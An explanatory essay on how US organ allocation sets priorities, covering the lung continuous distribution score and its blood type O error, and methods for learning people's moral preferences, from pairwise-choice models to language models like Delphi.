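Until March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, sorted lung candidates into classes and worked through them in order. Miller and Alcorn (2021) write in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for the network's board, that a candidate 249 nautical miles from the donor could come ahead of a much more urgent one at 251. The new system, continuous distribution, ranks all candidates by a single score out of 100. UNOS, the organisation that ran the network at the time, wanted a model that would separate clinical decisions from ethical ones.

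Analysts first estimated the weights that would roughly reproduce the old rankings, and distance came out at 81%. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, explains that this figure comes from comparing a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over less extreme distances the weight was far lower, though still the largest. For the same reason, people can't sensibly say how much more urgency matters than distance without knowing whether the distance is ten miles or a thousand.

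The network then put an AHP exercise online, and 196 people submitted answers. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. Participants took an average of eight minutes to make 16 comparisons. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part, according to the OPTN (2020) summary of a lung committee meeting. Staff told the meeting that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample.

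Some comments in Alcorn's report suggest that respondents did not always understand the questions. One respondent seems to have thought that "medically harder to match" described a person who matched the donor exactly. Several objected to a question about surviving for one year after the transplant because they considered a year too short to be the goal.

The table shows the weights implied by the old policy, the respondents' weights when each professional or patient group counts equally, and the weights the committee finally chose.

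| | Old policy | Respondents | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | none | 11% | 5% |
| Efficient placement, mainly short travel | 81% | 10% | 10% |

The final weights for children and travel are close to the respondents', but the committee also relied on simulations and its own judgement. Committee members originally gave urgency nearly three times the weight of survival, whereas respondents rated the two about equally. Simulations helped to settle this difference. In them, 435 people died on the waiting list under the old system, 260 under equal weights, and 231 when urgency had double weight. But doubling the weight for urgency led to slightly more deaths after transplant, and equal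 weights gave the best survival overall. Miller and Alcorn told the board that the community wanted urgency and survival to make up about a quarter of the score each, more than the 18% and 19% in Alcorn's table.

The committee also switched to a five-year survival measure in response to the complaint about one-year survival. This was probably an improvement, but the respondents' ratings came from a question about one-year survival.

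The committee gave past organ donation a weight of 5%, although respondents favoured about 12%. It reasoned that a larger weight would take points from other factors and that former donors are extremely rare among candidates. The arithmetic does not support the first reason, because if all the other weights shrink in proportion, candidates who have never donated stay in the same order among themselves and only former donors move up. The rarity of former donors is, if anything, a reason to give them a larger weight.

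Besides setting the weights, someone has to decide how to convert a patient's condition into a rating from 0 to 100. For survival after a transplant, the committee used a straight line, so every extra day counts the same. For urgency, it used a curve, so losing a day counts more for someone with four days left than for someone with a hundred. Miller and Alcorn defend the difference by calling urgency a matter of equity and survival a matter of utility. Their argument is reasonable, but it is a moral argument about the shape of a curve, and the AHP exercise covered only the weights.

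### The blood type error

A curve of this kind caused the new system's worst problem. Patients with blood type O, who made up about half of the waiting list, can normally take lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to anyone. Blood type had a weight of 5 points out of 100, which was meant to help type O patients.

The rating for blood type was (100^p − 1)/99, where p is the share of donors whose lungs a candidate cannot take. For type O, p is about 0.50, which gives a rating of 9.1% and a score of 5 × 0.091 = 0.455 points. Only a candidate incompatible with every donor would have received all 5 points, and no blood type is incompatible with every donor. Blood type therefore nominally made up 5% of the score, but it could never separate two candidates by even half a point. The committee had used the same steep curve for height and antibodies, which do make some candidates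 incompatible with almost every donor.

*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reported that transplants for type O patients fell from 308 in the three months before the launch to 276 in the three months after it, while transplants for every other blood type rose. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Total transplants rose by 11.2% in the first six months, but Medical Xpress (2024) noted that the monitoring report also recorded a fall for type O recipients, from 646 to 601.

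Before the launch, the committee considered giving type O patients more points, but decided against it because simulations predicted that these patients would do better under every option. Swanner explains that the simulation had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the predicted transplants were medically impossible.

Hospitals could ask a review board to raise an individual patient's score, but this was not practical for half of the waiting list. According to an OPTN (2023) summary of the committee's August meeting, the board's chair said that it could not handle so many requests and that patients at hospitals unaware of the option would lose out. In September 2023 the network instead rescaled the curve so that type O patients received all 5 points, eleven times as many as before. Type B went from 0.24 to 2.24 points and type A from 0.05 to 0.30. The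 weights that the public had helped to set, including the 5 for blood type, did not change.

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, found that the transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% after the correction but remained the lowest of any blood type. They estimated that if the corrected score had been in place from the launch, type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants and type A patients about 49 fewer. About 105 patients would have died or become too sick for a transplant with or without the correction, but the corrected score would have meant roughly five fewer among type O and four more among type A. So the correction moved some of the burden of the shortage from one group to another. There was a good case for this, since type O patients had made up half of the list but received 35%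 of the transplants.

Other results were better in the first year, when the transplant rate rose by 16% and the death rate on the waiting list fell by 29%, according to *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* shows no change in survival six months after a transplant. By the second year, about 14.5% of type O lungs were still going to other patients, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of a May committee meeting.

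But the median distance lungs travel rose from 193 nautical miles before continuous distribution to 379 after it began, and to 417 in the three months after the blood type correction, according to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

### The 2026 changes and the plans for kidneys and hearts

Travel has since become the main dispute. In May HRSA (2026) announced that emergency changes to the weights were already in effect, to reduce travel. Organisations that place organs sometimes skip the top candidates and offer an organ to someone lower on the list. In June HRSA (2026) said that this had become more common for lungs after 2023 and that new weights should make placement more efficient.

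The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups had written in February to object that the network was moving points from blood type and short stature to travel, although its own lung committee unanimously opposed the change. They cited modelling that predicted more deaths on the waiting list, and argued that the skipping of candidates had largely resolved itself. Respondents in 2020 had ranked efficient placement last of six goals on average, but consulting stakeholders before the launch did not stop the network from changing the weights later.

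The dispute has also delayed continuous distribution for other organs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* describes an order to the network to pause this work until it has dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. The OPTN (2025) meeting summary shows that the heart committee was still drafting questions for its simulations on 1 July 2025. The next OPTN (2025) summary shows that two weeks later the committee was discussing the pause, and several members were deeply worried about the safety of heart patients. According to the OPTN (2026) board summary, a working group on out-of-sequence allocation was only starting to plan its remedies in March 2026. Kidneys and hearts therefore remain under their older systems, and continuous distribution for hearts was still under consideration in October 2026.

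### Asking people about results

The pause gives the heart committee time to consider asking a different kind of question. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that asking people to compare patients, or the features of patients, confuses means with ends, because respondents have to guess how prioritizing one kind of patient will affect the whole system. They would rather ask people what results they want and let a computer work out which patients to choose. The blood type error illustrates their concern, since no respondent had asked for fewer transplants for type O patients.

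Participants saw two imaginary versions of the US heart system side by side, each described by six totals. In one pair, option B had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A and added 0.7 years of life per donor. But it had 95 fewer transplants, including 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged areas. Participants could choose either option or say the choice was too close to call.

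The method assumes that each person's preferences are linear, meaning a weighted sum of the six totals. Without some such assumption, the task can become unmanageable. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if all anyone knows is that more of a good result is never worse, finding the outcome that best satisfies just two people can, in the worst case, require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of goals. This is a good reason to want simple preferences, but it is not evidence that people have them.

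If preferences are linear, each time someone prefers option X to option Y, the software can discard every set of weights that would score Y higher. It asks up to 30 questions, choosing pairs that split the remaining possibilities roughly in half. It then asks the participant to compare a small sample from a list of millions of possible outcomes, and uses the answers to eliminate outcomes that could not be the person's favourite. It stops when the weights are accurate to within a set margin, provided the answers are reliable.

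The 26 people who finished were recruited from academic communities and needed 39.8 questions on average (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten more, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of these correctly, or 80% excluding "too close to call" answers. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers did not penalize mistakes on pairs that the model scored as nearly equal.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict people's answers better than the weighted sum, since it need not assume linear preferences. For 13 participants who had explained some of their choices in writing, they gave three language models the answers and explanations and had them predict the remaining answers. None of the methods they tried beat the weighted sum, which was right 82.3% of the time, against 79.2% for the best language-model method. With ten questions per participant, that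 is 107 correct answers against 103, and at least two of the three models were small. The result supports using the simpler method, but the difference is too slight to show that people's preferences are linear.

Participants' average weights were 0.37 for years of life gained per donor, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.12 for the transplant rate. Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match got 0.10, those for patients from disadvantaged areas 0.09 and travel 0.04. The researchers trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to these weights and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. They compared each policy with the best possible allocation by someone who knew in advance which donors and patients would appear. Current policy achieved 0.66 of that ideal and the neural network 0.95.

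That comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because nobody designed current policy to satisfy these 26 people. A more revealing baseline is a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life. That policy scored 0.92, so most of the improvement over current policy was available without asking anyone about the other five goals. The elicited weights did change who benefited, however. Patients from disadvantaged areas had a transplant rate of 66.2% under the new policy, versus 60.8% under the simple one.

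### What people miss when they judge totals

None of the six totals is specific to children or former living donors. Respondents to the lung exercise had put patients under 18 first on average, but participants in the heart study could favour them only through years of life gained. Researchers could add a total for each group, but they would have to think of the group first, just as someone writing a rule has to think of each exception.

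Some moral reasons also make little sense when expressed as totals. One respondent in Alcorn's report argued that living donors had stepped in to help someone else and that the system should do the same for them. This is a claim about what the system owes a particular person, and it would hold even if honouring it made the yearly figures slightly worse. A patient who lost two years of waiting time to a clerical error has a similar claim. A national survival rate would not reveal that unfairness, though it would probably be obvious to anyone who looked at the patient's file.

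Two policies can also have identical totals and treat individuals very differently. Suppose both achieve the same transplant rate for disadvantaged areas, while one helps patients across the country and the other helps only those near large hospitals. Participants comparing the totals would call the policies equal, but many might change their minds if they saw a few of the patients the second policy passed over.

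However, people who judge only individual patients cannot see the combined effect of their judgements. The lung committee had to consider that effect when it corrected the blood type points, so it looked for a curve that would raise transplant rates for type O patients, keep the reduction in waiting-list deaths and avoid much extra travel. This is close to what Zilberstein and colleagues recommend, though the committee chose the goals and compared a handful of options by hand.

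Working from results also makes the choice of policy depend entirely on the simulation. The faulty lung simulation misled a committee that was using it as one source among several. A program that searches for the policy with the best simulated results would have relied on the simulation alone, and might well have selected policies that required impossible transplants.

A transplant network could guard against both kinds of mistake by asking people first about overall results and then about individual patients. After finding a policy that produces the totals they want, it could show them several dozen pairs of patients whom the new policy ranks differently from the old one. If they accept most of the changes, the totals probably included what they cared about. If they keep objecting to the same kind of change, such as an adult moving ahead of a child, the list of goals is missing something.

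## Fitting a model to people's choices between cases

People who struggle to say how much more urgency should count than distance can often say which of two patients should get a kidney. A designer can therefore collect verdicts on many pairs of cases and have a computer find the weights that best reproduce them. But the designer must make some strong assumptions about how a person's choice relates to the weights behind it.

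### From verdicts to weights

The designer first chooses the features the model may use and generates pairs of cases that differ on them. People then choose between the cases in each pair, a computer fits the model to their choices, and the designer tests it on pairs that were not used to fit it.

Most studies use some version of the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each case has a score s, and the probability that someone prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

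P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give each patient 50% of the choices. In the pair of kidney patients that divided opinion, patient A received 63.2% of the choices, so the gap between the scores is ln(0.632/0.368), or about 0.54. In the easy pair, where one patient received 99.2%, the gap is about 4.82, nearly nine times as large.

If each score is a weighted sum of features, this is the same as logistic regression on the differences between the two patients. A has 5 more years of life to gain, 1 more dependent, 2 fewer years of waiting, 20 fewer hours of weekly work, and is one level less obese. The weights therefore have to satisfy, roughly:

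5w_life + w_dependents − 2w_waiting − 20w_work − w_obesity = 0.54

Countless sets of weights would put A ahead. People could care a great deal about years of life, or about dependents. Telling these explanations apart requires verdicts on other pairs, so researchers usually vary the features at random. The computer then searches for the weights that make the whole set of verdicts most probable.

Fitting also sets the scale of the points. The invented points gave A 35 and B 32, and that gap of 3 would predict a 95% share for A. To match the real share, each point has to count as only about 0.18. The model still predicts a majority for A, but a much smaller one.

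Economists call this a random utility model. It assumes that a person attaches a value to each option, that a random error shifts each value, and that the person picks the option with the higher result. Errors with a Gumbel distribution give the formula above, and errors with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution give a closely related model called probit. Neither formula identifies where the randomness comes from. A share of 63.2% could mean that everyone leans slightly towards A but sometimes picks B, or that 63.2% of people are sure about A and the rest are sure about B. A hospital would have to defend its decision very differently in these two situations.

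### A survey that broke ties in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues followed this whole procedure for kidney exchange, where an algorithm often has to choose between equally large sets of transplants. They first asked 100 people online to name four patient attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Aspects of health that people can partly control, such as diet and drug use, got 53 and 5 mentions, and other aspects of health got 44 and 9. Dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, but the researchers kept only the top three categories.

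This seems fairer than letting programmers choose the features, and it excluded race, which most participants thought was unacceptable to use. But an open question records what comes to mind, which may differ from what people would endorse. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more participants to mention it. Freedman and colleagues also point out that 30 participants might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly, though only nine thought of it. Having dependents may have been left off the list for the same reason.

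The researchers gave each of the three features two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, half of them with the two patients in reverse order on the screen, which produced 8,092 verdicts.

| Patient | Share of choices won | Bradley-Terry score | Evenly spaced weight |
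|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no cancer | about 63% | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, no cancer | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.994 |
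| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The scores in the table are e^s, so the predicted chance that people choose one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The model predicts that people will choose the top patient over the second 1/1.236 of the time, or 81%.

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with one number each for age, drinking and cancer. Its score for a patient with two drawbacks is the product of the scores for each drawback alone. The published scores don't follow this pattern, apparently because the table lists them by profile number but orders its rows by popularity. When matched to the right rows, they give the same ranking as the eight separate scores and similar values, such as 0.038 instead of 0.036 for the young heavy drinker with past cancer. Adding the values s therefore describes the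 average verdict well, at least for these eight patients.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then selects, from the solutions that reach this number, the one whose patients have the highest total score. Participants had never chosen between different numbers of patients, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to let the scores decide such cases.

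That restriction was wise, because the scores would have produced strange results. One patient of the most popular type would have outweighed four of the second most popular type, since 4 × 0.236 is only 0.944. A high score means that people reliably choose a patient, even if they value that patient only slightly more than the alternative. If everyone agreed that one extra day of life should decide an otherwise equal case, the patient with the extra day would win every time, and the model would give that patient an enormous score.

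### Which patients lost

Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with pairs joining and leaving the pool and half of the planned matches falling through. The algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the scores. It matched each type of patient about equally often without the scores, but using them made it match the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular.

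Almost all of this difference was among pairs in which the patient had blood type O, the donor had type AB, or both. Such pairs are hard to match, so the algorithm often has to choose among them. Other pairs were about as likely to find a match as before, whatever the patient's age or drinking habits. A 70-year-old heavy drinker could therefore lose a lot with type O blood but little with type AB. Survey participants had not asked for this and did not know the patients' blood types, but their disapproval mainly hurt patients who already had the worst chances of a match.

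When the researchers replaced the scores with the evenly spaced weights in the table's last column, the algorithm matched each type of patient about as often as before. If two equally large solutions differ by one patient, the algorithm chooses the one with the higher-scoring patient, however large the gap. The size of the scores can matter when more patients differ, though such cases evidently made little difference overall. For example, one patient of the most popular type and one of the least popular have a combined score of 1.003, against 0.472 for two patients of the second type, so the algorithm prefers the first pair. With the evenly spaced weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.998, so it prefers the second pair.

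A designer who only needs to break ties can use a ranking, which is easier to obtain and defend than a set of decimals. A ranking is not enough for a score like the one for lungs, which adds points for several different things. In that score, the size of the rating for blood type affected who received transplants, even though type O already had the highest rating of any blood type.

Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They would want medical experts, patients, donors and hospital staff to take part, and they would want the features to have more than two values.

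### What a choice between two patients can hide

Some moral views concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, someone may want older patients to receive a fair share of kidneys over the year. Whether the next kidney should go to a 70-year-old then depends on who received the others, but a question that compares two patients doesn't include that information.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such a priority inseparable. The test is to change a rule's decision in one case, keep its other decisions fixed, and work out how much better or worse the rule becomes according to that priority. If the priority is to save as many people as possible, the result is the same whatever the rule does in other cases, but if it is proportionality, the same change may improve one rule and worsen another. Flanigan and Si show that Bradley-Terry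 and related models are the special case in which every priority is separable. They also show that the most strongly inseparable priorities have no effect on people's answers, so asking more people, or the same people more questions, would not reveal them. This is a better argument for asking about overall results, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for hearts, than the complaint that respondents find it hard to predict the effects of their choices.

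A forced choice can also make indifference and conflict look alike. Flanigan and Si use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit one of two things. If these are an old sandwich and a plastic bag, hardly anyone cares. If they are a person's mother and a thousand strangers, the person has very strong reasons on both sides. Someone who has to answer may pick almost at random in either case, and a Bradley-Terry model would then give the two options similar scores. Flanigan and Si instead add up the reasons for each option separately. Low totals on both sides mean indifference, and high, similar totals mean conflict.

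In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed. It also seems more honest, since a designer would probably want to know that a respondent found a case agonising. Participants in the heart study answered "too close to call" on 12 of the 260 test questions, but it isn't clear from their answers which kind of closeness they meant.

### Thresholds and interactions

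Even when a view concerns only the two patients, a weighted sum may misrepresent it. Suppose someone cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. A linear model has a single weight for dependents, so it treats going from none to one the same as going from one to two, underrating the first step and overrating the second. More data won't fix this. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued more broadly in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that how much one moral factor matters can depend on which others are present.

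Neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, can reproduce such patterns. But they have so many parameters that it is hard to tell which pattern they have learned. That makes it hard to give a patient the explanation they deserve when they ask why someone else got the kidney.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, proposed a model that is more flexible than a weighted sum but still readable. They drew on interviews in which people described the shortcuts they use. The model first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less credit for each additional year. It then adds up the edited values and compares the patients:

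P(A over B) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)])

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature i, hᵢ is the editing function for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference into a probability. If every hᵢ only multiplies the feature's value by a weight and σ is the logistic curve, the model reduces to the linear Bradley-Terry model. In a more general version, the editing function for one feature can depend on the value of another.

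Editing can change a verdict. Cousins and colleagues tested their model partly on simulated decision-makers with known rules. One of these gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, to each patient with any dependents, and to each who has waited more than six years. In the pair that divided opinion, A gets the point for years of life and B gets the point for waiting. Both get one point for dependents, and A's second dependent adds nothing. They tie at two points each, so the choice depends on random noise.

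### The axioms behind the two-stage model

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from five axioms about how choice probabilities behave:

- **Complementarity:** the order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C, by a continuous formula that is the same for all patients.
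- **Codomain span:** for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival against whom the patient would have exactly that probability of winning.
- **Noninteractive compositionality:** the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** the same holds for all features outside a chosen set, while the features in that set may alter how the others count.

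The first three assumptions imply that each patient has a single score and that an S-shaped curve turns the difference between two patients' scores into a probability of choosing one over the other. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum with one term per feature. Replacing the fourth with the fifth allows interactions between features. The curve is logistic if we also assume that adding a third patient never changes the ratio between the first two patients' chances of being chosen.

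Weak transitivity is more demanding than its name suggests. Under the logistic curve, if 63.2% prefer A to B and 63.2% prefer B to C, then 74.7% must prefer A to C, whoever the patients are. It also rules out a shortcut that some people use, which is to count how many features favour each patient. Suppose three patients rank as follows, with 3 the best:

| | Years of life | Dependents | Waiting time |
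|---|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Patient Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Patient Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a decision-maker takes a shortcut and picks whichever patient is better on more features. With three features, X can beat Y on two, Y can beat Z on two, and Z can beat X on two. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because X would need a higher score than itself. One of the five simulated decision-makers used this shortcut. The two-stage model predicted better than both logistic regression and a neural network for the other four, but not for this one. Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe an ideal and that real choices sometimes violate them. They leave open whether a system should copy how people actually decide or a tidier version of it.

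### How well the two-stage model predicted verdicts

The real data came from the two kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with a failed attention check, Cousins and colleagues had about 383 answers each from 15 people in the first experiment and about 330 each from 40 people in the second. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the answers for fitting and the rest for testing, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows the average share of test answers that some of the models predicted correctly.

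| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry with scores from a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Ordinary neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression at predicting real people's choices, and accuracy varied far more than that between individuals. It was clearly better for the simulated decision-makers, several of which the researchers had built to use thresholds. Perhaps real people use thresholds less than they say. Thresholds may also have mattered little in these experiments because most features had only three possible values. Either way, a designer who wants only accurate predictions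 has little reason to choose the two-stage model over logistic regression.

The case for the two-stage model is that people can learn more by reading it. For one participant, known as P4, it predicted 78% of verdicts, against 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. All three models indicated that dependents and drinking mattered most to P4. The two-stage model also indicated that going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that years of life gained mattered only for a patient with no dependents. P4 could agree or object to this description, but nobody has asked them to, and Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that the model's readability still needs testing with users.

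P4's answers are also a reason to choose features carefully. Dependents were one of the two things that mattered most to this person, but Freedman and colleagues had left them out because too few people mentioned them unprompted.

### Choosing the next question

Few people will answer more than 300 questions. In the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues, participants who quit did so after 8.3 questions on average. Choosing pairs at random also wastes many of the questions people do answer, because when one patient is better in nearly every respect, a designer can guess the answer and learns almost nothing from it.

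Active learning uses the answers so far to pick the next question. One approach is to ask about the pair that the current model scores closest to a tie. Another is to ask the question on which the sets of weights that are still plausible give the most different predictions. In simulations with six goals and error-free answers, Zilberstein and colleagues found that random questioning had not reached the target accuracy after 250 questions, while a standard active method needed at most about 50 and their own needed fewer. A rival method was about as quick, but when answers contained errors, the estimates from Zilberstein and colleagues' method had 30% less error.

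All of these methods assume that a person's early answers are a good guide to what they think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people for whom this assumption fails. The researchers asked each simulated person up to 50 questions about cases with 3 to 15 features, and compared two active learning methods with choosing questions at random.

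In some simulations, people changed their minds partway through. They might start to rely on a single feature, consider more features, or switch to entirely new weights. With five features and a change after ten questions, the better active method usually recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because its early questions had narrowed down a view the person no longer held.

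Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the model didn't match how people decided. Choosing the questions carefully helped little if people used a short series of if-then rules and the researchers fitted a linear model, or if people relied on many features that the model lacked. This matters for kidney allocation, where people report using thresholds and a file may leave out something important.

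The effect of noise depended on its source. The better active method still needed fewer questions when people had fixed weights but made errors in applying them. When the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning was rarely better than asking questions at random. Participants in the kidney experiments sometimes changed their answers to the same pair, and it is hard to tell from the answers alone which kind of noise was responsible.

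Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as ignoring the first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones. Most of these require knowing in advance how people's judgements will probably shift. The simulations are also artificial, because they change a respondent's weights all at once at question 20, which would not happen with a real person. Still, they show that a method's efficiency with consistent respondents is a poor guide to how it will perform on moral questions.

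Another drawback of active learning is that it selects questions to suit one model, so the answers may be less useful for fitting a different one later. A designer can protect against this by including some random pairs throughout and keeping them for testing.

### When a model does better than the person it copies

Psychologists have found that a model fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than that person because it is more consistent. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each had rated 861 patients using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings without using the true diagnoses, then compared the psychologist's ratings and the model's with those diagnoses.

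The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. The most accurate psychologist reached 0.39 and the most accurate model 0.43. According to Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), 26 of the 29 models beat the psychologists they were based on. Goldberg attributed this to clinicians getting tired, bored and distracted, which causes random errors that a model of their general policy leaves out. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed much of the error, and this average had a correlation of 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 for a model of it.

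Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did. Even crude weights can work. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings of graduate students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, although the committee's figure came from only 23 students.

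All of these studies had an outcome to check against, such as a diagnosis, a survival time or a later rating. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined many such studies and found that models did better than judges overall, with a larger advantage where the outcome was objective than where it was subjective or a test score. This doesn't show that a model of someone's moral judgement would be better than the person's own judgement. In kidney allocation, for example, doctors can check who survived, but not who should have had the kidney.

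Goldberg's own equation shows what is missing. The model's advantage over the judge is

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

G measures how closely the judge's linear policy matches the best possible linear policy. Rₑ measures how well a linear formula can predict the truth, and Rₛ measures how well one can predict the judge. C measures how good the judge's exceptions to the formula are. Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ and 0.08 for C. The first part of the equation comes to 0.072 and the second to 0.046, so the model is more accurate than the psychologists. If C had been above about 0.13, the psychologists would have been more accurate.

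Of these quantities, only Rₛ can be measured for a moral judgement without first deciding which verdicts are right. Suppose someone nearly always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, but once chooses the other. They may have been tired, or noticed something unusual about the other patient's case. A linear model removes the exception either way. Goldberg could look up the diagnosis to see whether such departures were mistakes, but the designer of a kidney model can only show the person their own verdict and the model's, and ask which one they stand by.

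## Using language models to judge cases described in words

If that person chose the other patient because a hospital had lost that patient's file, a fitted model cannot take the reason into account unless its designer included a feature for lost files. A language model, which is a neural network trained on a very large amount of writing to predict text, does not need a list of features. It can read a case described in ordinary words, such as "patient B has waited seven years, two of them because the hospital lost her file." This makes language models an obvious candidate for judging open-ended cases, but a model may still give the lost file no weight, or far more weight than people would.

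A designer can train a language model further on people's verdicts, so that it predicts what those people would say about a new case. Alternatively, the designer can describe the case in a prompt to a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, and ask for a verdict. Prompting is much cheaper because it doesn't require collecting human verdicts, but then nobody has decided whose judgement the model is supposed to represent.

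### Delphi and its 1.7 million verdicts

The best-known model of the first kind is Delphi. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training it to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. They merged four existing collections of everyday situations and crowdworkers' verdicts into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million entries. Software rewrote the entries into a common format. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement to agree with, and added the opposite statement, that doing so is rude, to disagree with. Some of the 1.7 million entries are therefore rewordings of a single human verdict.

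Delphi started as a model with 11 billion parameters that already had some common sense about the physical world, such as the danger of touching a live wire. After about three days of training on the Norm Bank, it could take a short description and label it good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, along with a phrase such as "it's rude". It handled some exceptions that a rule's author would have to think of in advance. For example, it judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child to be okay, and killing a bear to please a child to be wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, adding context always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's.

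Delphi scored 92.8% on cases held back from training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, which is an easier test for Delphi than predicting what they would have said themselves. However, a comparison over nearly 100,000 test cases gave a similar figure, 93.2%. Delphi also reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, so most of the test cases were probably easy.

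Among general-purpose models, GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict moral judgements. But GPT-3's improvement suggests that part of Delphi's lead came from training on the kind of answer the researchers wanted, and GPT-4 might have closed much of the gap if its prompt had included examples too.

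Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make. It had trouble with odd questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, which is one reason the team also built a version with explicit rules. It also misjudged some cultural norms. It correctly treated a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. The crowdworkers behind the Norm Bank were mostly educated, white and American.

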